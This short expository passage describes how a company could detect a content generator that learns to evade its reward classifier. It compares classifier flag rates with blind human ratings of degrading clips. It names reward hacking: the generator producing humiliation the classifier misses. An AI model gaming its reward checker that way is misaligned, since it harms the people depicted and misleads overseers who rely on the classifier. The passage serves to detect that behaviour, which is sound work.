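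A company could check whether the generator is improving or just learning to evade the classifier. After each round of tuning, it could compare the share of clips that the classifier flags with the share that human judges rate as degrading in a blind review. If both fall, the reward is working. If the classifier's share falls while the judges' share rises, the generator has found a kind of humiliation that the classifier doesn't detect, and another round of tuning will produce more of it.
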